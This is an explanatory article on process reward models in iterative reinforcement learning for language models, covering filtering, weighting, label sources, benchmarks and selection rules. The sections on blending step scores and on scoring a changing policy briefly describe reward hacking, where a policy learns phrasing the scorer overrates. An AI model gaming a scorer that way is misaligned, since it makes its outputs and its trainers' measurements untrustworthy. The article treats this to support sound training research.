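# Process reward models as data filters in iterative reinforcement learning

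## The training loop: attempts, step scores and rounds

A process reward model (PRM) scores the intermediate steps of a piece of work, such as the lines of a mathematical solution, and not only its final answer. Developers use PRMs in reinforcement learning, where a language model attempts tasks, receives scores, and is updated to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The step scores can serve as the reward that training tries to increase. Developers can also use them only to filter which of the model's own attempts it trains on next, while a check of the final answer supplies the reward.

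### The parts of the loop

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Given the prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token from those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a policy is anything that turns a situation into probabilities over actions. Here the policy is the language model under training, and $\pi(a|x)$ is the probability that it writes the response $a$ to the prompt $x$.

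A rollout, or trajectory, is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the policy. Because sampling is random, eight rollouts for the same algebra problem can follow eight different series of steps and end in several different answers.

An outcome reward scores only the final result. When the right answer is known, a short program can assign +1 if the rollout's answer matches and −1 if it does not. Such rewards are reliable and hard to cheat as long as the checker is sound (*VeriGate*, 2026), but they do not show which steps were useful.

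A PRM supplies that information, but less reliably. It scores each step, which may be a line of reasoning, a strategy proposed in a negotiation or an action by an agent. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts a new step at every line break. The score of step $h$ depends on the prompt and on all the steps up to and including $h$, but not on later steps. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a common form in which the score is the predicted probability that the step is correct. The PRM learned to make that prediction from labelled examples, and it can be wrong.

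### One round

A round is one cycle of the following:

1. The policy produces several rollouts for each prompt.
2. A checker gives each rollout its outcome reward.
3. The PRM scores every step, and the trainer usually boils the step scores down to one number per rollout, such as their mean.
4. A selection rule keeps some rollouts and drops the rest.
5. The trainer updates the policy on what remains.

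The updated policy then generates the next round of attempts. In one set-up, Ye and colleagues sample 16 attempts per prompt and train on 8 of them.

Some developers run the loop in separate rounds. They freeze the policy, build and score a whole dataset, select from it, train on the selection, and then sample again. This lets them inspect the data before training on it. They must also choose which model to start each round's training from. RAFT continues from the current model, while the older STaR returns to the original pretrained model every time (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025, *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*).

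In online training, selection happens within every batch, so a round lasts one batch. The data always comes from the current policy or one very close to it, and the PRM has to score rollouts as fast as the current policy produces them.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO (an update method explained below), tested the value of fresh data on a model of 1.3 billion parameters. One version trained on correct rollouts from the starting model, the other on correct rollouts from the current policy. They performed about equally early on, when the current policy was still close to the starting model, but the version with fresh data was clearly ahead later. Training in separate rounds falls somewhere in between, since the data ages during a round and is new again at the next. A reward model fitted to an earlier policy may also no longer suit the current one, so in a two-round experiment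 with a larger model, *DeepSeekMath* retrained the reward model on the policy's latest rollouts, mixed with 10% of older data. Both rounds helped, the first more than the second.

### Two ways to update the policy

Rejection sampling is the simpler method. It discards the rollouts that fail a test and trains the policy to imitate the ones that pass. If $D$ is the set of kept prompt-and-response pairs, the trainer adjusts the policy to raise

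$$\sum_{(x,a)\in D} \log \pi(a|x),$$

which is the same calculation as ordinary fine-tuning on examples written by people, except that the model wrote the examples itself.

Selection is trivial with a right-or-wrong check, but a graded score requires a rule for choosing which responses to keep. Lambert illustrates this with five prompts and four responses to each. Keeping the best response to each prompt yields one example per prompt, including a mediocre one that scored 0.6. Keeping the five best responses overall yields two examples for the third prompt and none for the fifth. The rule therefore also determines which problems the model practises. Even a plain correctness check has this effect. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) notes that, with a fixed number of attempts per prompt, the kept data leans towards easy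 prompts. At eight attempts each, a problem that the policy solves 90% of the time contributes about seven rollouts on average, and one that it solves 10% of the time contributes fewer than one.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, learns from failures as well. It compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

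$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

A positive advantage makes a rollout more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. In the standard version with outcome rewards, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage. Clipping limits how far one batch of data can shift the probability of any token.

If five of eight rollouts are correct (+1) and three are incorrect (−1), the mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. Every squared reward is 1, so the variance is 1 − 0.25² = 0.9375 and the standard deviation is about 0.968. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct rollout 0.75/0.968, or about +0.77, and each incorrect one −1.25/0.968, or about −1.29. Each incorrect rollout counts for more because there are fewer of them, and the eight values sum to zero before rounding.

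If only one of the eight had been correct, it would have received an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure −0.38. Lambert describes dividing by the standard deviation as a trade-off. It introduces a bias by inflating the advantages in groups where almost all rollouts got the same result, but a lone success on a hard problem may be especially useful to learn from.

If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the prompt drops out of the update. GRPO therefore filters prompts by outcome even without a PRM. Xiong and colleagues found that most of GRPO's lead over a plainer policy-gradient method came from dropping the all-wrong prompts, and that the normalisation itself did little. Some trainers make the filter explicit. For example, *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a GRPO variant that admits only groups with at least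 one correct and one incorrect rollout.

Training only on successful attempts works nearly as well as GRPO. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, Xiong and colleagues averaged 56.3% on three benchmarks with GRPO, 56.1% with an improved form of rejection sampling and 52.3% with the basic form. Rejection sampling learned faster at first, but the policy's outputs also lost variety faster, and GRPO eventually overtook it.

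The usual measure of that variety is entropy. For the next token, with probabilities $p_i$ over the vocabulary, it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69 (with natural logarithms). If one of them has 99% of the probability, entropy is about 0.06. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) treats entropy as a proxy for the range of reasoning paths that a model can sample. Some decline is normal as a model becomes more confident. Entropy collapse is the point at which exploration has stopped, and it can happen early. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of failed training runs, Verma (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at training step 30. Collapse is bad for any scheme that selects data, because if eight rollouts are near-copies, a filter has nothing to choose between and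 GRPO's advantages are all close to zero.

### Why checking answers is not enough

Ye and colleagues show a rollout that answers this problem. Four coins of 1, 2, 3 and 5 cruzeiros should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams respectively. One is counterfeit and is either too heavy or too light, but it is not known which. What is the smallest number of weighings on a balance scale that will identify it?

The rollout first weighs the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. With 3 grams on the left and 8 on the right, the scale should tip to the right even if every coin is genuine, so the tilt doesn't help identify the false one. The rollout still treats the tilt as evidence of which coins are suspect, bases a second weighing on that, adds illustrative code, and concludes that the answer is 2.

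The answer, 2, is correct. A valid plan weighs 1 + 2 against 3 and then 2 + 3 against 5. If the first weighing balances, the 5-gram coin is the counterfeit. If it does not, the 5-gram coin is genuine, and the two results together identify the counterfeit among the other three. The rollout contains nothing like this plan, but a checker that checks only the final number gives it +1.

If that rollout is one of the five correct ones in the worked case, GRPO assigns +0.77 to every token in it, including the useless weighing, just as it does for a rollout with a sound plan. Rejection sampling trains the model to imitate the whole text. Conversely, GRPO assigns −1.29 to every token of a rollout with sound reasoning but an arithmetic error in the last line, including the correct steps.

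Ye and colleagues put the problem into a formula. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the policy reasons validly, and suppose that valid reasoning always reaches the right answer while flawed reasoning reaches it with probability $\epsilon$. The share of correct answers is then

$$\alpha + \epsilon(1-\alpha).$$

The second term accounts for flawed rollouts that reach the right answer by luck. If half of all rollouts are valid and one in five flawed rollouts reaches the right answer, 60% of answers are correct, and one in six of those rests on bad reasoning. Training on outcomes reinforces these lucky rollouts along with the valid ones.

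The real share may be larger. Ye and colleagues, using the language model Claude as judge, found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the correct responses among 2,000 samples from the Qwen 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. They concede that such a judge only approximates careful human reading, so the figure is approximate. From here on, a "flawed-correct response" means one with a right answer and an error in the reasoning.

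### Filter, weight or reward

A PRM that works as intended gives the coin rollout's weighing steps low scores. Trainers can use those scores in different ways, and the differences are easiest to see in the same group of eight rollouts. Suppose the PRM's mean step score is 0.3 for the flawed-correct rollout, 0.9 for each of the four sound ones and 0.5 for each of the three incorrect ones.

A filter uses the scores only to decide which rollouts enter training. Here it drops the coin rollout, and GRPO recomputes the advantages for the remaining seven from their outcome rewards alone.

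Weighting keeps every rollout but scales its influence. The coin rollout counts at 0.3 of its normal strength, and the sound ones count at 0.9. The answer check still determines whether training makes a rollout more or less likely.

When the step score is used as a reward, the policy is trained partly to raise it. The trainer usually blends the two rewards by multiplying the mean step score by some factor and adding the result to the outcome reward. Ye and colleagues use a factor of 0.8 for their comparison runs. With that factor, the coin rollout's reward is 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 1.24, and a sound rollout's is 1.72.

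| Use of the step score | Flawed-correct rollout | Sound correct rollouts | Incorrect rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| Filter | not in the data | +0.87 | −1.15 |
| Weight (on correct rollouts) | +0.23 | +0.70 | −1.29 |
| Reward (blending) | +0.41 | +0.86 | −1.28 |

On these numbers, blending favours the sound rollouts, but it also rewards any change that raises the step scores, whether the reasoning has improved or the policy has merely found phrasing that the PRM overrates. Exploiting a scorer's errors to raise the score without doing the task better is called reward hacking. Incorrect rollouts can also earn positive step bonuses, and *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that these bonuses can distort training even when the PRM is good or a filter has cleaned the data.

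A filter removes only some of this pressure. Training makes rollouts that pass more likely, so the policy can still drift towards steps that the PRM scores too highly. But once a rollout has passed, a higher score gives it no extra weight in training.

*DeepSeekMath* describes each training method by its data source, meaning what the policy trains on, and its gradient coefficient, meaning how strongly and in which direction training changes each token's probability. A filter changes the data source, while weights and rewards change the coefficient and can do so step by step. In *DeepSeekMath*'s version of GRPO with step scores, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it, so two tokens in the same rollout can have quite different advantages. *ScalePRM* (2025) tests a weighted sum of 0.8 times an advantage for the whole solution and 0.2 times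 an advantage built from its steps. Both methods use step scores as rewards in the sense used here.

The label matters because results for one use do not carry over to another. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), the accuracy of a small Qwen model trained on PRM scores without answer labels fell from about 53% to almost zero within 30 to 40 updates, with each of three PRMs. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a data-analysis agent trained with step scores in its reward beat one trained on outcomes alone, and its entropy stayed at about 0.18, while the other's fell to 0.12. Both experiments put the step scores into the reward, so neither tests using the scores only to select data.

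## How steps are scored, and how accurate the scores are on fixed tests

A PRM learns from labels produced by people, by sampling or by another language model. These labels do not all measure the same thing, so a score of 0.9 can mean that a step is correct, that the policy will probably reach the right answer from there, or that the step made the right answer more likely.

### Correctness, value and progress

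Whether a step is correct depends only on the problem and the text so far. A step's value is the probability that a particular policy will reach the right answer if it continues from there, so it changes with the policy. Progress compares the value after the step with the value before it, here by dividing one by the other. Four invented cases show how the measures come apart:

| Step | Correct? | Value before | Value after | Progress |
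|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound step that opens up the solution | yes | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Sound step on a problem that the policy can rarely finish | yes | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Error that the policy usually notices and repairs | no | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Correct restatement of the problem | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Keeping only steps with a value above 0.5 retains the error and drops the sound step on the hard problem. Requiring progress of at least 0.8 keeps all four steps. Requiring progress above 1 removes the error, but also the restatement and the sound step on the hard problem.

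In practice, scorers give low scores to some correct steps and high scores to some incorrect ones. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both from a PRM trained on sampled values. The PRM gave 0.40 to a step that correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23. In another solution, it gave 0.89 to a step that treats 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37.

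Researchers disagree about what a PRM's score should measure. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) defines a good step as one that could lead to the correct answer, because reaching that answer is the purpose of reasoning. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, reply that this describes a value model, and that a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct. Correctness is more useful for filtering finished rollouts. The answer check already shows whether a rollout succeeded, so predicting success adds little, but judging whether each step is correct can expose flawed reasoning behind a correct answer. Value and progress scores matter more where steps have no agreed right or wrong, as in negotiation.

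### Labels from people

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on final answers with feedback on steps. Feedback on final answers needed fewer labels to produce correct answers, but reducing errors in the reasoning required feedback on steps or an approximation of it. *AutoPRM* (2024) restates that paper's definition of a significant error, which is a step that is wrong or that makes the correct answer unreachable unless the solver revises the step.

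Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), collected human labels on a much larger scale. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 usable step labels on 75,000 solutions. To qualify, labellers had to agree with reference labels at least 75% of the time in a screening test. For about 95% of the data, the researchers ranked candidate solutions with their current PRM and sent labellers the most convincing wrong ones. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) describes this loop, which focused labelling on wrong solutions that the PRM scored highly.

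Annotators also need a rule for labelling steps after the first error. Suppose a solution gives x = 2 when x is 3, followed by valid algebra using 2. *AutoPRM* marks every later step incorrect, while the PRM800K annotators stopped labelling at the error. Neither rule accounts for solutions that later correct the error, which current reasoning models can produce.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, therefore train a PRM to predict two probabilities for each step: $\alpha$, that it breaks sound reasoning, and $\beta$, that it repairs broken reasoning. If $p$ is the probability that the reasoning was sound before the step, the new probability is

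$$p(1-\alpha) + (1-p)\beta.$$

A step with $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.05$ lowers the score from 0.9 to about 0.19. If the next step has $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.7$, the score rises to about 0.75.

### Labels from sampling

*Math-Shepherd* replaced the annotators with a language model, called the completer, which finishes the solution several times from the step being scored. A program then checks the final answers. The Monte Carlo step value is the share of these continuations that reach the correct answer. If six of eight succeed, the value is 0.75. The soft label is this value, while the hard label is 1 because at least one continuation succeeded.

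An estimate of 0.75 from eight samples has a standard error of about 0.15. Hard labels, which are positive if any continuation succeeds, can also be wrong. If the completer recovers from an error one time in five, the chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is $1 - 0.8^8$, or 83%, so the incorrect step will usually get a positive label. If the completer succeeds only one time in twenty after a correct step on a hard problem, that step will get a negative label 66% of the time. Sampling more continuations makes the second mistake less likely but makes the first almost certain.

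Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, derive a label between hard and soft. For a success share $p$ and a setting $\eta$, it is

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\left(pe^{\eta} + 1 - p\right).$$

When six of eight attempts succeed, the label is 0.88 at $\eta = 2$ and 0.97 at $\eta = 10$, the two settings in the main experiments. As $\eta$ approaches zero, the label approaches the fraction of attempts that succeed, which is 0.75 in this example.

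Labels can also record progress. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels a step positive if its value is at least 0.8 times the value before it. A step that lowers the value from 0.9 to 0.75 is still positive, since the ratio is 0.83, but one that lowers it from 0.9 to 0.6 is not. The paper also samples more continuations for problems that the policy rarely solves, up to 128 per step, because a few samples would often contain no successes.

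*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applies a similar rule to steps in writing software tests. The researchers inspected 450 of the resulting labels by hand and corrected 46 (10.2%).

### Labels from a judge

A judge is a general language model prompted to check each step. Unlike sampling, it assesses correctness directly, but the accuracy of its labels depends on how well it spots errors.

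The reliability of a judge's labels varies with the kind of step. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains a PRM for a model that searches for information, reports that its researchers checked the judge's labels on 50 trajectories and agreed with 84% of them. The paper also compares the judge with a frontier model using kappa, a measure of agreement that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.82 on answer steps, 0.52 on search steps and only 0.12 on reasoning steps. The paper attributes the low figure to the subjectivity of judging whether a thought adds useful information. Reasoning steps made up only 10% of the audit, but they matter most for a filter meant to catch bad reasoning.

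### Training the scorer

Whatever the source of the labels, a PRM usually learns by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For a solution with $T$ steps, where $y_t$ is the label of step $t$ and $r_t$ is the PRM's score between 0 and 1, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\right].$$

If the label is 1, a score of 0.95 adds 0.05 to the loss and a score of 0.2 adds 1.61. If the label is 0.75, the loss is lowest at a score of 0.75 and higher at 0.95. Soft labels therefore train the PRM to predict the completer's success rate. Hard Monte Carlo labels train it to predict whether at least one continuation will succeed, which is a much weaker requirement.

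Most PRMs are language models adapted to score each step of a solution. Some have a new final layer that outputs a number after each step. Others predict one of two marker tokens, and the probability of the positive token is the score. Both kinds process the solution in one pass and write no explanation.

A generative PRM writes out its reasoning before it scores a step. Zhao and colleagues' model first writes an analysis of the step and a short Python program to check it. Software runs the program and returns the output. The model then writes "Yes" or "No", and the probability of "Yes" is the score. The model can repeat this several times and average the scores. This method takes a lot of compute for a filter that has to keep up with online training. Sixteen rollouts of ten steps each require 160 analyses per prompt, or 1,280 with eight repeats.

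### From step scores to one number

A filter usually needs one score per rollout. Suppose a PRM scores four steps at 0.95, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, and the filter keeps rollouts that score at least 0.5:

| Rule | Rollout score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.74 | kept |
| Minimum | 0.20 | dropped |
| Product | 0.15 | dropped |
| Last step | 0.90 | kept |

The mean of the step scores dilutes errors. If nine steps score 0.9 and one scores 0.2, the mean is 0.83. The minimum is stricter, but a single false alarm is enough to drop a rollout, and longer solutions have more steps that could trigger one. If a PRM wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, independently of one another, the filter keeps a fully correct solution 77% of the time with five steps and 60% with ten. The product penalises length even without false alarms, since twenty steps at 0.95 multiply to 0.36. Splitting the same text into more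 steps therefore lowers its product.

*Math-Shepherd* scores a solution by the minimum of its step scores, and Zhang and colleagues use the product. Gan and colleagues use the last step's score, which suits their PRM because that score already takes account of earlier errors and repairs. In *PRISM* (2026), a verifier marks each step +1, 0 or −1 and judges the final answer separately. A solution whose answer the verifier accepts scores at least 0.5, and higher step marks raise the score further. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore never drop a response that reached the correct answer through flawed steps, provided the verifier had accepted the answer.

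Zhang and colleagues also found that several existing PRMs often gave their lowest score to the final answer step. A filter that uses the lowest step score would then mostly repeat the answer check.

### Accuracy on ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the test that later PRM papers commonly report. Each of its 3,400 cases is a mathematics problem with a written solution, and the scorer must find the earliest wrong step or conclude that every step is correct. The problems come from GSM8K (grade-school exercises), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both Olympiad-level). Twelve Qwen and Llama models wrote the solutions, and annotators with doctoral-level mathematics located the errors. The team discarded a solution if no three annotators agreed after five had checked it. This rule and a few other exclusions removed about 30% of the solutions.

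The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: $a$, on solutions with an error, and $b$, on solutions without one.

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A scorer that approves nearly everything gets a low F1, because F1 is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on error-free solutions and its accuracy on faulty ones. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data passed 95% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions but located the error in only 4% of the faulty ones, for an F1 of 7.7 out of 100.

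Among solutions with the right final answer, human annotators found an error in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, so a filter has the most to remove on hard problems. Ye and colleagues' figure of about 26%, which came from a language-model judge, is in the middle of the range found by the annotators.

Zhao and colleagues list average F1 scores over the four sets:

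| Scorer | Source of training labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | Monte Carlo | 31.5 |
| Qwen PRM, 7B, on PRM800K | people | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | Monte Carlo and a judge, where they agree | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | same | 78.3 |
| GenPRM, 7B, one analysis per step | progress and a judge, where they agree | 75.2 |
| GenPRM, 7B, eight analyses per step | same | 80.5 |
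| GPT-4o as judge | none | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B as judge | none | 83.7 |
| o1-mini as judge | none | 87.9 |

QwQ-32B and o1-mini are general reasoning models, and both beat every PRM in the table. They date from 2024 and early 2025, so a current model would probably do better. Most of GenPRM's gain also comes from reasoning. It scored 80.5 with written analysis and code, and 79.3 with written analysis alone, while a model trained on the same solutions and labels without written analysis scored 60.0. The labelling rule made less difference. The score was 75.2 when the rule required progress of at least 0.8, 72.3 when it required at least 1, and 73.2 with hard Monte Carlo labels. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) also improved on Monte Carlo labels, on all four sets, by using a label that favours steps that move the model towards the known answer.

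Accuracy on hard problems is lower than the averages suggest. In Xie and colleagues' breakdown, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM 7B finds the first error in 72% of faulty GSM8K solutions but only 55% of faulty Omni-MATH solutions, and it wrongly flags 17% of error-free Omni-MATH solutions. These figures do not translate directly into a filter's error rates, because ProcessBench counts a faulty solution as a miss if the PRM flags the wrong step, whereas a filter would still drop it.

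A filter also needs a cut-off, and the right one can differ between subjects. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test of logical and scientific reasoning, sets a separate cut-off for each subject when a PRM produces graded scores. It identifies only two open PRMs trained entirely on reasoning outside mathematics.

*Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) also uses PRMBench, which has 83,456 step labels on 6,216 problems. The benchmark covers redundancy and circular logic as well as plain mistakes, and its builders created these errors by altering correct steps.

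An older kind of test, Best-of-N, can rank PRMs in the opposite order. The policy writes $N$ responses, the PRM selects one, and only the final answer counts. Zhang and colleagues trained otherwise similar PRMs on different labels and tested them both ways:

| Labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
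| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The differences on Best-of-8 are small, and a majority vote did better than all three, at 66.2%. Even so, the reversal makes sense because Best-of-N gives full credit for choosing a response that reaches the right answer through flawed steps. A PRM that tolerates such responses is therefore not penalized, though it would make a poor filter. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, likewise treats telling right answers from wrong ones and finding wrong steps as different properties that need separate tests.

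Neither test shows which features of a step produce its score. In *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained step-level reward models on different parts of the same solutions, then used each one to choose every next step of a small Llama model's solutions from five candidates. Accuracy was 86.2% on GSM8K and 38.6% on MATH when the reward model saw the full text, and 85.8% and 39.6% when it saw only the equations. A reward model that saw the plan for the next step but not its calculation gave barely better accuracy than using no reward model.

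The explanatory prose added almost nothing, so these models seem to have learned mainly from the mathematics. As filters, they could miss mistakes in reasoning written in words. In the coin problem described earlier, the arithmetic is correct, and the mistake is in the inference from the tilt of the scale.

### Cleaning the labels

Monte Carlo labels often differ from human labels of correctness. Xie and colleagues used seven Qwen completers to produce hard labels for PRM800K test steps, and these matched the human labels on 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. A bigger completer did not help. Labels from the 32-billion-parameter model matched on 63.1% of steps, less than those from a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. A stronger model fails less often after a correct step, but it also reaches the right answer more often after a wrong one.

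Their first correction targets these rescues. A language model checks whether each successful continuation explicitly revises the step under test. If it does, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. If all six successes in the earlier example had revised the step, the value would fall from 0.75 to 0, and the hard label from 1 to 0. A single success without a revision would keep the hard label at 1. With this correction, agreement with people rose to between 66.7% and 71.0%.

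The second correction uses the PRM itself. After a first round of training, its score replaces any label that differs from it by more than 0.3. Training then repeats with limits of 0.2 and 0.1. The method assumes that a large disagreement usually means a bad label, which is risky because about three labels in ten still conflict with human judgement. But F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with the raw labels to 44.3 after the first correction and 57.4 after both.

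On a Best-of-8 test with a 14-billion-parameter policy, the PRM trained on raw labels chose the right answer 71.5% of the time, less than the 72.7% the policy achieved with a single answer. The PRM trained on corrected labels reached 75.9%, about the same as majority voting (75.8%). Xie and colleagues did not use either PRM in reinforcement learning.

Another approach is to discard solutions with doubtful labels. Zhang and colleagues' consensus filter cleans the PRM's training data before the PRM scores any rollouts. It keeps a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and a judge place the first error at the same step. About 40% of 860,000 solutions survived. The resulting PRM clearly beat one trained on unfiltered Monte Carlo labels, and roughly matched one trained on the judge's labels while using less training data. Hard labels also did better than soft ones after filtering, although noise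 had hidden any difference before.

Zhao and colleagues discarded about 51% of their candidates in a similar way, leaving 23,000 examples. *Athena* (2025) keeps only steps that a weak completer and a strong one label the same way, and it uses no judge.

All such filters favour clear cases, and so does ProcessBench, which excludes solutions on which annotators disagreed. A PRM trained on filtered data can therefore score well on ProcessBench and still be unreliable on borderline steps in new rollouts.

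Active learning instead looks for the unclear cases. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attaches several scoring heads to one language model. Each head starts from different random values, so the spread of their scores indicates how uncertain the PRM is. A judge labels only the solutions in which, for at least one step up to the first predicted error, the heads' scores average between 0.05 and 0.95 or have a standard deviation above 0.005.

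This rule kept 563,030 of 1,061,763 trajectories (53%) for labelling. The final PRM scored 75.0 on ProcessBench, slightly above Qwen2.5-Math-PRM 7B, at an estimated 6% of that model's labelling cost. To test whether the selection itself helped, the researchers trained separately on 256,000 selected solutions and 256,000 random ones from the same pool. The selected set gave consistently better results.

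### Scoring a policy that keeps changing

ProcessBench measures accuracy on a fixed set of short solutions, averaging between five and nine steps, written by models that were current in 2024. A policy in training produces new text every round, and its later rollouts may be longer, contain subtler errors or include revisions midway. Zheng and colleagues point out that Monte Carlo labels depend heavily on the model that generated them and may not carry over to steps by other models. The labels may also not carry over to later versions of the same policy, which after enough rounds is in effect another model.

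A higher score on a fixed test also does not guarantee better training. Gan and colleagues trained one version of their PRM only on step labels and another only on final outcomes. The step-label version scored higher on ProcessBench (58.3 against 56.2), but the policy it helped to train had a lower average on six mathematics benchmarks (59.8% against 61.6%). They used the PRM scores as rewards for prompts on which every rollout had failed, rather than to filter data, so the result may not hold for filters.

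Repeating the test on fresh rollouts in each round would help if the labels came from an independent source. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that evaluation becomes circular when the judge is from the same family as the one that supplied the training reward. Duan and colleagues suggest running their active learning during training, which would direct new labels to steps where the PRM's scores have become uncertain. Because only uncertain cases go to the judge, this would miss steps that the PRM overrates with high confidence, which are the steps a policy learns to produce when it exploits the PRM.

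## Rules for deciding which scored data to keep

Most selection rules depend on oversampling, in which the policy generates $n$ responses to a prompt and the trainer keeps $m$ of them. Some rules apply a fixed standard to each response, while others compare it with the other responses to the same prompt.

The example below uses the same eight rollouts for one prompt. Five are correct, with mean step scores of 0.92, 0.81, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.35, and three are incorrect, with mean step scores of 0.70, 0.30 and 0.15. The trainer wants to keep four. The incorrect rollout at 0.70 could be sound reasoning with an error in the last line. The correct ones at 0.40 and 0.35 could be flawed-correct responses, or valid solutions that the PRM scores too low. Without a filter, GRPO gives each correct rollout an advantage of +0.77 and each incorrect one −1.29.

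### Absolute thresholds

A threshold rule keeps every rollout that scores at least $\tau$, usually provided its answer is also correct. *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied such a rule to about 20,000 trajectories that strong models had produced on tool-use tasks. A language model scored each turn against a rubric, and a trajectory qualified if it reached the right outcome with a mean turn score of at least 0.65. The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3 model on the 5,000 highest-scoring trajectories, and separate copies on 5,000 random trajectories with correct outcomes. With three tries per task, the models trained on the selected data passed nearly 30% more tasks at least once than those trained on the random data, at all three sizes.

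However, a pass also required a good process score, and the grader that assigned it had also selected the training data. Part of the gain may therefore come from training the models to produce work that this grader scores highly. The task score, which a separate grader assigns, also rose, from 0.326 to 0.410 for the smallest model and from 0.551 to 0.637 for the largest. The experiment trained models to imitate other models' work in a single round, so it did not test repeated filtering of a policy's own rollouts.

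In the example, requiring a correct answer and applying a step-score threshold of 0.65 keeps only two rollouts. To keep four, the trainer would have to lower the threshold to 0.40. A threshold of 0.5 on the step score alone also keeps four, but one of them is the incorrect rollout that scored 0.70.

Thresholds can require a lot of sampling because the number of rollouts that pass varies. If one rollout in twenty passes on a hard problem, the policy needs 80 attempts on average to produce four that pass. With a fixed limit of eight attempts, that problem contributes no data about two-thirds of the time. Easy problems contribute more as the policy improves, and a threshold that was strict in the first round may exclude almost nothing by the fifth.

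During training, *B-STaR* (2024) adjusts both the score threshold for keeping a response and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the policy's outputs are. It chooses the settings with the highest average "balance score". A prompt's balance score reaches its maximum of 1 when at least a target number of responses are selected and all of them are correct. The score falls if the threshold is so strict that too few responses remain, or so lax that wrong ones are included.

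### The top k per prompt

A top-$k$ rule keeps the $k$ highest-scoring rollouts for each prompt. Every prompt then supplies the same amount of data, so hard problems stay in the dataset, but their highest-scoring responses may still be poor.

Keeping the four highest-scoring rollouts in the example selects three correct ones (0.92, 0.81 and 0.55) and one incorrect one (0.70). Rejection sampling without an answer check would train the policy to imitate the incorrect solution. GRPO with outcome rewards would instead penalize that solution heavily, even though it has the best reasoning of the incorrect rollouts. With three correct rollouts and one incorrect, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +0.58 and the incorrect one gets −1.73.

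Ranking only the correct rollouts gives scores of 0.92, 0.81, 0.55 and 0.40. This suits rejection sampling, but GRPO can't learn from these rollouts because all four have the same reward.

Even with graded rewards, keeping only the highest-scoring responses can hurt reinforcement learning. Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025) warn in *Not All Rollouts are Useful* that this removes negative feedback and can significantly degrade performance. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school mathematics, with points for correct answers and proper formatting. The rule that did best in their comparison kept responses with both high and low rewards.

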